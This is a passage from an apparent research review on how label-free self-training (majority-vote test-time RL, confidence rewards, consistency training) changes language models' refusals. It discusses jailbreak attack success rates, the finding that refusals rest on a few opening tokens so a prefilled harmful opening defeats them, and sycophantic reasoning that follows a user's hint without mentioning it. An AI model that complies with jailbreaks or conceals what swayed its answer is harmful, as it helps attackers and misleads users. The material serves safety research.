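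The argument also covers each prompt only in isolation, but training on one maths problem can change the model's answers to others. If the model receives no harmful requests during adaptation, none of the votes used for training concern refusal.

### Selection by score

Other methods sample several answers, score them and train on the best. Africa and Mani prove a result about this step, their Proposition 3.2. Fix a prompt $x$ and draw $k$ independent answers $Y_1,\dots,Y_k$ from the model. Give each a score $S$, keep the highest-scoring answer $Y^\star$, and break ties at random. Let $M(Y)=1$ if an answer is misaligned, meaning that it shows the unwanted behaviour, and let

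$$\eta(s)=\mathbb{P}\big(M(Y)=1\mid S(Y)=s,\,x\big)$$

be the probability that an answer with score $s$ is misaligned. If $\eta$ never falls as the score rises, then

$$\mathbb{P}\big(M(Y^\star)=1\mid x\big)\;\ge\;\mathbb{P}\big(M(Y)=1\mid x\big),$$

and the left-hand side never falls as $k$ grows. If $\eta$ never rises, the inequality reverses. (The paper's main text prints a strict ">", but the full proof gives only "≥". With a flat $\eta$ the two sides are equal.)

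The proof is short. The best of $k$ scores is at most $t$ only when all $k$ scores are, so

$$\mathbb{P}(S_{(k)}\le t)=\mathbb{P}(S_1\le t)^k\le\mathbb{P}(S_1\le t),$$

where $S_{(k)}$ is the best score. Selection thus shifts the score upwards. It looks at nothing except the score, so a selected answer with score $s$ is misaligned with probability $\eta(s)$, like any other answer with that score. The rate of misalignment is therefore the average of $\eta(S_{(k)})$ after selection and the average of $\eta(S_1)$ before it, and raising the scores cannot lower the average of a function that never falls.

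Suppose high and low scores are equally likely, and answers are misaligned 60% of the time when the score is high and 20% when it is low. A single answer is then misaligned 40% of the time. Choosing the higher-scoring of two answers gives a high score three times in four, so the chosen answer is misaligned $0.75\times 60\% + 0.25\times 20\% = 50\%$ of the time. Choosing from three answers raises the rate to 55%, and adding more cannot raise it above 60%.

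The proposition's heading states that selection amplifies misalignment "iff" higher scores imply more of it, but the proof establishes only the "if" direction. If low, middle and high scores are equally likely and have misalignment rates of 20%, 10% and 60%, $\eta$ falls before it rises, yet picking the higher-scoring of two answers raises the overall rate from 30% to 39%.

Of the five ways of producing pseudo-labels that Africa and Mani compare, only self-confidence clearly meets the proposition's conditions. The candidates in diverse decoding don't all come from the same distribution, and self-refinement has no scored candidates to choose from. The proposition also describes only the selected answers, not the model later trained on them. Africa and Mani found $\eta$ nearly flat in most of their experiments, so selection can't be the main cause of the changes they measured.

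### Training on the model's own text

Fine-tuning moves a model towards its training text whether or not anyone has chosen among candidates. Let $P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)$ be the model's distribution over answers to a prompt, and $Q(\cdot\mid x)$ the distribution of the pseudo-labels it trains on. Africa and Mani define the shift between them, over a set of prompts $\mathcal{D}$, as

$$\Delta_{\text{dist}}=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

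The KL divergence is the average log ratio of an answer's probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P_\theta$, taken over answers drawn from $Q$. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

$Q$ and $P_\theta$ can differ even when the model wrote every answer itself, because of how the system generates the text. For self-confidence, Africa and Mani sample at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. They drop the least likely tokens and stop after 256 tokens. The longer prompt in self-refinement and the added grade in self-rewarding also shift the distribution.

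Suppose a single token determines whether a model refuses or complies, with probabilities of 60% and 40% respectively. Sampling at a temperature of 0.7 produces refusals 64% of the time. Always choosing the most likely token produces refusals 100% of the time, a KL divergence of $\log(1/0.6)\approx 0.51$ from the original distribution. Training on either set of answers would make refusals more common, even without voting on answers or selecting among them. If the model initially refused 40% of the time, both procedures would make refusals less common.

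The argument fails when $Q$ and $P_\theta$ are the same. *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation* (Kumar, Ma and Liang, 2020) shows that a classifier trained on its own probabilities, without rounding them to hard labels, already has the lowest possible loss, so training may never change it. The equivalent for a language model is training on plain samples at a temperature of 1. The average gradient from these samples is zero, but several passes over a few hundred of them would still fit the model to their chance features.

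A large $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ also doesn't show what changed. A model that started giving shorter answers could have the same $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ as one that started refusing less often. $\mathcal{D}$ contains the adaptation prompts, so if those are all about billing, $\Delta_{\text{dist}}$ doesn't measure changes in how the model responds to prompts about account theft. Africa and Mani think this shift is the main cause of their results, but largely because they ruled out selection, and they say a complete causal account is still missing.

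### Refusal may rest on a few opening tokens

A general drift in the weights would matter less if refusals were robust. But in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken them. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that this happens because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins.

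Llama-2-7B, a base model from Meta without safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions. Forcing each reply to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced the figure to 2.1%. The base model could evidently complete a refusal once it had the opening, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by teaching the opening alone. The safety-trained version began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful content 42.1% of the time.

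Why would training stop at the opening, when its examples contain whole refusals? Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trace this to a property they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to carry on in the direction a text has already taken. In their idealised version, for every $\epsilon>0$ there is a position $t_c$ in the reply after which

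$$p_{\text{base}}(y_{t+1}\mid x,\,y_{:t})>1-\epsilon,$$

where $y_{:t}$ is the reply so far. The base model is then nearly certain of each further token, in refusals and harmful answers alike.

This affects training because a token that the model already expects changes the model little. With the usual loss, the gradient on the correct token's score has size $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave that token. The size is 0.95 if the base model gives "cannot" a probability of 5% at the start of a reply, but 0.01 if it gives a word late in the refusal a probability of 99%. Lyu and colleagues prove that, with a small enough learning rate and some bounds on the derivatives, this pattern persists throughout training, and the model's predictions late in a reply stay close to those of the base model.

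The actual probabilities are well short of the ideal. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B they rise sharply after the first few tokens, but Lyu and colleagues have to argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text, and they claim support only for a soft version of their assumption. At 0.5, their bound on the gradient is so loose that every possible prediction satisfies it, so the theorem guarantees nothing. It is still plausible that later tokens receive smaller gradients.

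If refusals are shallow in this way, a small change at the start of a reply has a large effect. Suppose the assistant opens with something like "Sure" for 2% of harmful requests, and 95% of those replies turn out harmful, for an ASR of 1.9%. An update on friendly billing replies that raised that 2% to 20% would raise the ASR to 19%, even if the rest of the model's behaviour stayed the same.

Qi and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning two safety-trained models on harmless data, once in the ordinary way and once with a penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions. The penalty was much stronger on the first five tokens of each reply than on later ones. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on harmful English prompts.

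| Harmless training data | Llama-2-7B-Chat: before | Ordinary | Opening held | Gemma-1.1-7B-IT: before | Ordinary | Opening held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 1.5% | 23.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 1.5% | 15.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School maths | 1.5% | 3.3% | 2.0% | 1.8% | 2.9% | 1.7% |

Limiting changes to the opening tokens of the Llama model's responses prevented most of the damage and only slightly reduced task performance. This is good evidence that the model's refusals depended on those tokens. But Google's Gemma model hardly changed under ordinary fine-tuning, so the fragility wasn't universal even among models of that generation.

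The training answers in this experiment came from labelled datasets, and the harmful prompts were not of a new kind, so the experiment tests neither unlabelled updates nor safety under a shift. Training on self-generated answers might do less damage. A model already assigns high probability to the openings of its own answers, so training on them should change it only slightly. Qi and colleagues used a similar effect in another experiment. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on its own answers to harmless instructions to keep those answers from changing while it learned new safety behaviour.

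This training taught the model to return to a refusal after a harmful opening. The model then gave harmful content after five harmful tokens 2.8% of the time, down from 42.1%, and it lost less safety in later harmless fine-tuning. So the shallowness of safety behaviour depends on how the model is trained. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) supports this with a staged form of preference training. On 200 unsafe responses, the staged method's average suppression of the unsafe text between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method.

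Models may also detect harm better than their output suggests. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that the internal signs that a reply is harmful become clearer as the reply goes on. But these signs appear mainly when the experimenters insert the special tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn, and much less in the tokens of the reply itself. An update could therefore leave the model's ability to detect harm intact while the model still gives a harmful answer.

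### When self-training provably helps

However, some theorems show that a classifier can improve on new inputs by training on its own labels. We can treat refusal as such a classifier, with one class for messages the model should refuse and another for messages it should help with.

Kumar and colleagues study a shift that happens in small steps, with self-training producing a new classifier at each step. They assume that:

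- at every step some linear classifier separates the classes well, with a margin of $1/R$ between the boundary and the data;
- no input moves further than $\rho$ in one step, and $\rho<1/R$;
- the share of each class stays the same.

Writing $L(\theta,P)$ for the loss on the old inputs and $L(\theta',Q)$ for the new classifier's loss on the new ones, they prove that with high probability

$$L(\theta',Q)\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L(\theta,P)+\alpha^*+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right),$$

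where $\alpha^*$ is the lowest loss any allowed classifier can reach on the new inputs and $n$ is the number of unlabelled examples. Small steps keep most of the labels right, so errors stay limited when the starting loss is low and the steps are few. The bound does allow the loss to at least double each time, and Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which it really does grow exponentially. By their formula, a starting loss of 0.02 can reach 0.5 within twelve updates, even with unlimited data.

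In practice, gradual self-training improved accuracy much more than direct self-training. A network trained on upright handwritten digits scored 31.9% on digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees. Self-training directly on the rotated digits raised this to 33.0%, while self-training through the intermediate angles raised it to 87.9%. On classifying school portraits from 1905 to 1973 by gender, the network scored 75.3% without self-training, 76.9% with direct self-training and 83.8% with gradual self-training.

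But the steps have to be small for each input. When Kumar and colleagues skipped the intermediate angles and slowly increased the share of fully rotated digits, accuracy was only 33.5%. The support company is in much the same position, because the share of Swahili messages may grow month by month, but each one is entirely in Swahili. A new market could also change the share of harmful requests, which the theorem assumes is fixed.

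Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, don't need gradual steps. They rely on the neighbours of each input, meaning the inputs that small changes or chosen transformations can link to it. Their expansion condition requires that any small set of inputs within a class has neighbours in that class with at least $c$ times its probability. A second condition, separation, requires that only a small fraction $\mu$ of inputs lie close to the other class. If $c$ exceeds 3 and the pseudo-labels are wrong for less than a third of every class, a classifier that fits the pseudo-labels while treating neighbours alike satisfies

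$$\text{new error}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\times\text{pseudo-label error}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu.$$

With $c=5$, a pseudo-label error of 10% and perfect separation, the new error is at most 5%. The correctly labelled neighbours of a mislabelled input outweigh it, so treating neighbours alike spreads the correct label to it.

Whether refusal errors are rare enough depends on the model and the language. In the earlier tests on translated harmful prompts, a rate of 9.3% unsafe answers would be low enough, but the test in which 79% of prompts got past the safeguards would not qualify. An operator who looks only at overall error could miss such a failure. If 1% of messages are harmful and the assistant complies with 79% of them, its total error rises by only 0.79 percentage points.

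Separation is harder to meet. "How do I get back into my account?" and "How do I get back into my wife's account?" differ by one word, but the assistant should probably help with only the first. In the example with $c=5$ and 10% error, the bound no longer guarantees any improvement once $\mu$ reaches 2%. Engineers can choose which changes to an input produce a neighbour, as BCT does with its wrappers, but they then have to know which changes leave the right response the same.

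The expansion condition requires harmful requests that the model already refuses correctly and that resemble the ones it gets wrong. A stream of billing questions contains hardly any such requests. The theorem also covers only a classifier trained on the labels in question, and voting on invoice totals produces no "refuse" or "help" labels.

Both theorems bound the error only on the new inputs. A network that has adapted to rotated digits can fail on upright ones without contradicting either theorem. Similarly, even if an assistant adapted to Swahili met every condition of the theorems, they would bound its refusal errors in Swahili but not in English.

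## What happens to refusals when a model trains on its own majority answers?

Because test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) rewards a model for matching its own majority answer, it should strengthen refusals on harmful prompts that the model usually refuses and weaken them on prompts that it usually answers. Khattar and colleagues tested this on five small models. Refusals became more common where the models already refused most of the time, but in one case where the model had mostly complied, it ended up always refusing. Adding 50 harmless prompts to the training stream raised the attack success rate (ASR) of all five models.

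### The experiment

Khattar and colleagues first presented the work at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference, in January 2026. They used instruction-tuned Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion. Each model trained for 250 steps, with eight prompts per step, on AMC, the school-competition problems that Zuo and colleagues had used. The system took 64 votes on every prompt and trained on 32 samples. It updated only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA) but applied no KL penalty to limit drift.

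The evaluation measured attack success rate (ASR) on three sets of jailbreak prompts: JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak and a set called Llama artifacts, which other researchers had tuned to defeat Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Another model, LlamaGuard3-8B, judged the replies.

In some runs the training stream contained only maths problems. In others it also contained jailbreak prompts from one of the three sets, equal in number to 60% of the maths problems, and the model was tested on other prompts from the same set. Jailbreaks therefore made up three in every eight training prompts, a far higher share than an ordinary support company would receive. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) before and after training, in per cent.

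| Model | JailbreakV-28k: maths only | JailbreakV-28k: mixed | WildJailbreak: maths only | WildJailbreak: mixed | Llama artifacts: maths only | Llama artifacts: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27 → 24 | 27 → 5 | 40 → 34 | 41 → 3 | 70 → 67 | 74 → 0 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22 → 21 | 22 → 10 | 36 → 38 | 36 → 2 | 76 → 77 | 82 → 94 |
| Llama-1B | 9 → 7 | 9 → 2 | 20 → 19 | 6 → 1 | 0 → 0 | 18 → 0 |
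| Llama-3B | 5 → 4 | 5 → 1 | 35 → 5 | 35 → 16 | 4 → 6 | 8 → 0 |
| Llama-8B | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 92 | 90 → 88 |

Neither kind of run involves much distribution shift, since competition maths was probably familiar to the models and the held-out jailbreaks come from the same collections as those in the mixture. But the experiment tests unlabelled updates directly, which few others do.

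### Mathematics alone

When the stream contained only maths, the attack success rate changed by at most six percentage points in 14 of the 15 cases. This is roughly what one would expect if none of the votes concerned refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues found a similarly small effect after ordinary fine-tuning on labelled school maths.

The exception is Llama-3B, whose attack success rate on WildJailbreak fell from 35% to 5%. Khattar and colleagues note this drop but don't explain it. It is too large to dismiss as sampling noise, and the same model showed no similar drop on the other two sets.

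*Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined after another kind of label-free training on reasoning tasks, self-play reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems and solutions it generates itself. So the flat results for majority-vote training on maths may not extend to training on reasoning tasks in general.

### Harmful prompts in the mixture

Mixing in jailbreaks lowered the attack success rate in 13 of the 15 cases. In one of the other two, the rate stayed at 1%, and in the other, Qwen-1.5B on the Llama artifacts, it rose from 82% to 94%.

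The two experiments sometimes report different starting values for the same model and set. Besides the gap already noted for Llama-1B on the Llama artifacts (0% and 18%), that model starts at 20% on WildJailbreak in one experiment and 6% in the other. For Qwen-1.5B on the artifacts, the tables give 76% and 82%, while the text gives 78%. The mixed runs used held-out prompts, and a different choice of test prompts could produce such gaps. Whatever the cause, Llama-1B's falls on these two sets (5 and 18 points) are no bigger than the gaps between its starting values. Qwen-0.5B's falls of 22 to 74 points are much bigger than the gaps between its starting values, which are at most four points.

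Runs on maths alone also give a better baseline than the untrained model, because they show what TTRL does without the harmful prompts. Compared with those runs, the mixed runs ended with a lower ASR in eleven cases, the same ASR in two and a higher ASR in two. One of the two higher cases, Llama-3B on WildJailbreak, is a rise only against the maths-only baseline. Its ASR fell from the untrained level in both runs, to 16% with jailbreaks in the stream and to 5% without them.

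### Does the more common behaviour win?

Khattar and colleagues conclude that TTRL reinforces whichever behaviour dominates on the added prompts. This agrees with the sharpening He and colleagues described. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a proof that a majority-vote reward drives the probability of the model's likeliest answer to 1.

The twelve cases that began with an ASR below 50% fit the claim. ASR fell in eleven and stayed at 1% in the other, where it had almost no room to fall. But these cases would look the same if training on jailbreaks simply made models refuse more, whatever they did before. To tell the two ideas apart, we need cases where the model mostly complied, and there are only three, all on the Llama artifacts:

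- Qwen-1.5B went from 82% to 94%, as the claim predicts.
- Llama-8B went from 90% to 88%, which could be noise.
- Qwen-0.5B went from 74% to 0%.

So the claim is wrong about the direction in two of 15 cases, while the cruder rule that refusals always rise is wrong in one.

An average of 74% could still hide some prompts that the model mostly refuses, but there is a limit to how much this can explain. Let $f$ be the share of prompts that the model answers harmfully more than half the time. On the remaining prompts its harmful rate is at most 50%, so

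$$0.74\le f+0.5(1-f),$$

which gives $f\ge 0.48$. At least 48% of the prompts therefore had a harmful majority. If voting had only strengthened the more common behaviour on each prompt, and the held-out prompts behaved like the training ones, ASR should have stayed at about 48% or higher. It ended at zero.

Sampling error can't explain this either. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* separates two kinds of voting error: the model's likeliest answer may be wrong, or the sampled majority may differ from the likeliest answer. The second error is very unlikely here. If a model refuses a prompt 26% of the time, refusals win an outright majority of 64 sampled answers less than once in 10,000 votes.

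### Which answers count as the same

Khattar and colleagues attribute this to their last-token parser, under which refusals match because they tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful replies split the vote.

This could reverse the outcome for Qwen-0.5B. If it refuses a prompt 26% of the time, about 17 of its 64 replies are refusals. If all 17 have the same ending, they win the majority vote unless at least 17 of the 47 harmful replies also share an ending. The system then rewards the refusals and penalises most of the harmful replies, even though there are nearly three times as many harmful replies as refusals. The proof in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* can still apply if "answer" means the extracted label and not the behaviour.

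It doesn't explain why Qwen-1.5B changed in the opposite direction on the same prompts with the same parser. That model refused 18% of the time, about 12 replies in 64. Perhaps 12 matching votes were too few, or its harmful replies ended more uniformly. Counting the winning labels during training would settle this.

The paper also describes the parser loosely. Its examples of refusal endings, such as "cannot comply", are longer than one token, and the last token of most English replies is a full stop or an end marker. If refusals and harmful replies both ended in a full stop, they would all match and the model would learn nothing from the vote. The code must do something more specific, and the results depend on what it does.

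Khattar and colleagues also changed the parser so that every reply without a numeric answer got the same empty label. Using Qwen-1.5B and JailbreakV-28k, they varied the share of jailbreaks from 5% to 60%, and refusals rose more as that share grew. They describe the effect as stronger than with the last-token rule. But the new rule gives a harmful reply that contains no number the same label as a refusal, so majority voting can reward both. One possible reason for the result is that harmful instructions often come as numbered steps, which a crude parser might extract as numeric answers. The trend did not hold consistently across models and jailbreak sets, and they leave this inconsistency for later work.

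LlamaGuard3-8B judged only whether replies were harmful, and the experiment did not test for over-refusal. Qwen-0.5B's 0% rate of harmful replies could therefore mean that it learned to recognise these jailbreaks, that it refuses most requests of any kind, or that it often produces nonsense. Its final maths accuracy of 13.3% makes total collapse unlikely.

### Harmless prompts

Khattar and colleagues then replaced the jailbreaks with 50 harmless prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions. They measured ASR on JailbreakV-28k, where every model had started out refusing most of the time. It rose in all five:

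| Model | ASR before | ASR after maths and harmless prompts | ASR after maths only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 27% | 38% | 24% |
| Qwen-1.5B | 22% | 25% | 21% |
| Llama-1B | 9% | 22% | 7% |
| Llama-3B | 4% | 20% | 4% |
| Llama-8B | 1% | 3% | 1% |

The rises for Qwen-1.5B and Llama-8B are too small to be strong evidence of an effect. During training on maths alone, the ASR of Qwen-1.5B had already varied between 21% and 25%, and that of Llama-8B between 0.5% and 2%. The rises of 11 to 16 points in the other three models are harder to attribute to this kind of variation.

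This is the paper's most worrying result for the support assistant. It can happen without anyone sending a harmful message. Billing questions and complaints are also more like ordinary instructions than like competition maths, so the near-flat result for maths alone is a poor guide to how updates would affect the assistant.

To explain why 50 harmless prompts weaken refusals, Khattar and colleagues suggest that majority voting rewards the model for following instructions, and that it then follows harmful ones too. They cite the 2023 finding by Xiangyu Qi and colleagues about fine-tuning on harmless data.

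The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than it looks, because fine-tuning makes a helpful reply more likely as a whole, while in TTRL the advantages within a group of samples sum to zero. If all 32 samples comply and begin with the same word, the increases and decreases in that word's probability cancel, apart from any difference in how the software weights long and short replies. The update then does not directly favour compliance over refusal, because the group contains no refusal to compare with.

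The vote is also nearly meaningless on such prompts. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, call rewards of this kind "inapplicable or poorly suited" to open-ended instructions. The system rewards some good replies and penalises others for reasons unrelated to quality. Perhaps the resulting drift damages the few opening tokens on which refusals may depend. Repeating the run with rewards assigned by coin flip would show whether the votes matter.

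### The lost gains in mathematics

TTRL is meant to improve accuracy, and every mixture reduced that improvement. The table shows percentage accuracy on AMC, averaged over 16 replies per problem.

| Model | Before | Maths only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama artifacts | With harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-0.5B | 8.0 | 14.8 | 10.7 | 13.0 | 13.3 | 14.4 |
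| Qwen-1.5B | 24.0 | 37.7 | 35.0 | 32.3 | 36.0 | 33.7 |
| Llama-1B | 6.2 | 10.8 | 6.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 6.2 |
| Llama-3B | 22.0 | 31.5 | 18.1 | 20.5 | 21.7 | 16.9 |
| Llama-8B | 6.5 | 14.0 | 9.0 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 9.5 |

Qwen-1.5B kept most of its gain, reaching 32.3% to 36.0% with jailbreaks in the stream, compared with 37.7% without them. The Llama models did much worse. In nine of their twelve mixtures, accuracy ended below where it had started. (The baseline is a little uncertain here too: in the harmless-prompt experiment, the maths-only figure for Llama-8B is 11.0%, not 14.0%.)

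A small part of the loss may come from less training on maths. Khattar and colleagues lengthened the mixed runs to 350 steps to match the amount of maths training in the runs without mixing. But the mixed stream had 60% more prompts, so matching it would have taken 400 steps, and the models got about an eighth less maths training.

The training logs suggest a larger cause, which is that the models often fell back on stock responses. Llama-8B often began its solutions with nearly the same words, "Therefore, which means that the...", whatever the problem. After training with WildJailbreak prompts, Llama-1B frequently replied that the problem was a classic and the answer was 0. If the harmful mixtures also contained 50 prompts, the maths set has about 83 problems, and an accuracy of 1.2% means the model solved one. A model that always answered 0 would get about the same score if 0 were the right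 answer to one problem.

Khattar and colleagues' own figures are evidence against their claim that a model gets worse at reasoning as it becomes safer, a loss they call a "reasoning tax". Harmless prompts made Llama-3B less safe and reduced its accuracy more than any set of jailbreaks did. Llama-8B lost all its maths ability on the Llama artifacts and still gave harmful answers 88% of the time. Qwen-0.5B had the largest safety gain, 74 points, and lost only 1.5 points in maths.

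The loss seems more likely to come from holding votes on prompts without a short, comparable answer. In one further run, the system gave rewards only when the majority answer was a number, and Qwen-0.5B trained on maths and jailbreaks showed neither the rise in refusals nor the loss in maths. This links both effects to the rewards on non-numeric replies, at least in this model. However, the rule was not a reliable safeguard, because deliberately composed inputs passed it and worsened safety.

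### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

A system can avoid the parser by rewarding confidence. *Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) applied RENT's entropy reward to safety prompts. The prompts came from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety-training dataset, with the labels and replies removed. Training ran for 30 steps of 512 prompts each, or about 15,000 prompts in total.

They then tested four models on 100 harmful requests, each rewritten with 20 jailbreak techniques.

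| Model | Attacks resisted before | Attacks resisted after | AMC before | AMC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 95.6% | 100.0% | 21.7% | 21.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.3% | 99.1% | 16.8% | 20.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 98.7% | 36.1% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8% | 99.9% | 43.4% | 47.2% |

The method works because these models are more certain of their refusals than of their harmful replies. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average entropy per token was 0.477 for safe replies and 1.161 for harmful ones. This difference also supports Khattar and colleagues' explanation that refusals are more uniform, though low entropy across a reply is not the same as a shared last token.

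A confidence reward can favour refusal even when refusals are rare. Suppose a model gives four replies to a harmful request, one refusal and three copies of the same harmful answer. A majority-vote reward gives each harmful reply an advantage of +0.58 and the refusal −1.73. If the refusal has an entropy of 0.477 and each harmful reply has an entropy of 1.161, the confidence reward instead gives the refusal +1.73 and each harmful reply −0.58.

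In real replies, the entropies of refusals and harmful replies overlap. Shen and colleagues report a gap of 0.6 to 1.0 standard deviations, depending on the model. If entropy were roughly normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a randomly chosen refusal would have lower entropy than a randomly chosen harmful reply only about 66% to 76% of the time. In the remaining pairs, the harmful reply would get the higher reward. Averaged over thousands of prompts, the reward still pushes the model towards refusal, but a model that had become confident in harmful answers, perhaps through earlier updates, would be pushed towards those answers instead.

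Two controls show that the confidence signal caused the change in resistance to attacks. Reversing the reward lowered the share of attacks that Llama-3.1-8B resisted from 84.3% to 72.1%, while random rewards left it almost unchanged at 85.2%. If random rewards were equally harmless in TTRL, drift alone could not explain the damage from the UltraFeedback prompts. However, Shen and colleagues trained for fewer steps and with a KL penalty, so the comparison is only suggestive.

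With that penalty at a tenth of the chosen strength, the model resisted 99.7% of attacks but lost 5.6 points on BBH, a set of varied reasoning tasks, and 3.7 points on a programming test. At ten times the chosen strength, it resisted only 93.6%. Maths accuracy rose early in training, then fell as the models grew more cautious and sometimes refused harmless questions. Shen and colleagues report results at 30 steps, where they saw the best balance between safety and ability. Although the training used no labels, choosing when to stop depended on tests with known answers.

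The jailbreak techniques count as a shift in the form of harmful requests because the training prompts did not use them. On the hardest technique, the trained Qwen2.5-7B resisted over 90% of attempts, while the comparison models resisted only 37%. But the paper has no dedicated over-refusal test and does not cover training on ordinary traffic with a confidence reward. All four models also resisted more than 80% of attacks on average before training, so it is an open question whether the method would rescue a model like Qwen-0.5B on the Llama artifacts.

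### Larger models and single requests

Published measurements of refusals after TTRL appear to stop at 8 billion parameters. Llama-8B changed least on JailbreakV-28k and WildJailbreak, but it started at 4% or less on both, so it had little room to improve. Its 2-point rise with harmless prompts was also the smallest of the five. These results are compatible with larger models being more stable, but results from one 8B model aren't enough to establish this.

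Some evidence on the role of model size comes from updates that last for only one reply. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) found that adapting a model to the text of a plain harmful request before answering it raised harmful compliance in smaller models, but hardly at all in the two largest, Qwen3 32B and Llama3 70B. This update uses next-token prediction on the request, so it involves no majority vote over the model's own replies. Antonelli and colleagues took the settings for the two large models from smaller models in the same families instead of tuning them separately, and they caution that better settings might have had a greater effect.

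## Can consistency training extend good behaviour to new prompts?

Consistency training takes its target from the model's answer to an easier version of a prompt, whereas majority voting takes it from the model's answers to the hard prompt itself. If a model refuses a plain request for a phishing email but writes one when the request is part of a film script, its refusal becomes the target for the film-script version. With researcher-designed wrappers around the plain prompts, consistency training has reduced sycophancy and has reduced jailbreaks much more. However, after this training, the largest model tested also refused many more harmless requests.

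### Reasoning that follows a hint

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced BCT to fix a fault in step-by-step reasoning. When a prompt hints at an answer, a model often argues for that answer without mentioning the hint. They applied BCT to GPT-3.5-Turbo, an early OpenAI chat model, using wrapped prompts in which the user favoured a randomly chosen option. Because the choice was random, they needed no answer key, and the model had no reason to learn that hints are always wrong.

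The training data had 10,000 such examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions with the model's own replies. The tests used different questions and always hinted at a wrong option. The table shows how much more often the model chose that option with the hint than without it, in percentage points. For "Are you sure?" and answer order, it shows how often the model changed its answer. The control is the same model fine-tuned on its own answers to prompts without hints.

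| Influence on the answer | Before | Control | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Prompt includes a wrongly answered example | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| A black square marks the right answers in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Prompt includes an argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of the options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
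| Average of all eight influences not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The last row is the most encouraging, because nobody can list every misleading cue in advance. About a third of that improvement also appeared in the control, so that part came from self-training in general. Varying the wrappers also helped. When Chua and colleagues trained with 64 paraphrases of the user's remark, the average influence of the other hints fell by 37%, compared with 20% when they used only one wording.

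Accuracy on questions without hints fell slightly, from 62.9% to 61.5%, and the control scored 61.1%. But on tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. A model that learns to ignore part of a prompt may also ignore text it should follow.

### Sycophancy in newer models

Irpan and colleagues repeated the sycophancy training on four of Google's open Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode turned off. They compared BCT with ACT, which matches activations instead of answers. They measured sycophancy on MMLU questions that included a wrong suggestion from the user, and accuracy on MMLU questions without one.

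| Model | Resisted the suggestion: before | BCT | ACT | MMLU accuracy: before | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4% | 80.0% | 82.4% | 76.9% | 78.7% | 77.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

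BCT and ACT each improved every Gemma model by about 10 to 15 points. Gemini had less room to improve. BCT improved it by about three points, while ACT made no clear difference to its sycophancy and lowered its accuracy by 2.5 points.

An experiment without any training suggests that ACT misses much of the possible gain. Irpan and colleagues copied the activations from the clean prompt into Gemma 2 2B while it processed the wrapped prompt, and the model resisted the suggestion 86% of the time. Training with ACT raised its resistance to only 64%.

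They also tested whether the answers must come from the model being trained. When they trained Gemini on answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo had written for Chua and colleagues, its MMLU accuracy fell from 90.3% to 66.4%, and it became more sycophantic.

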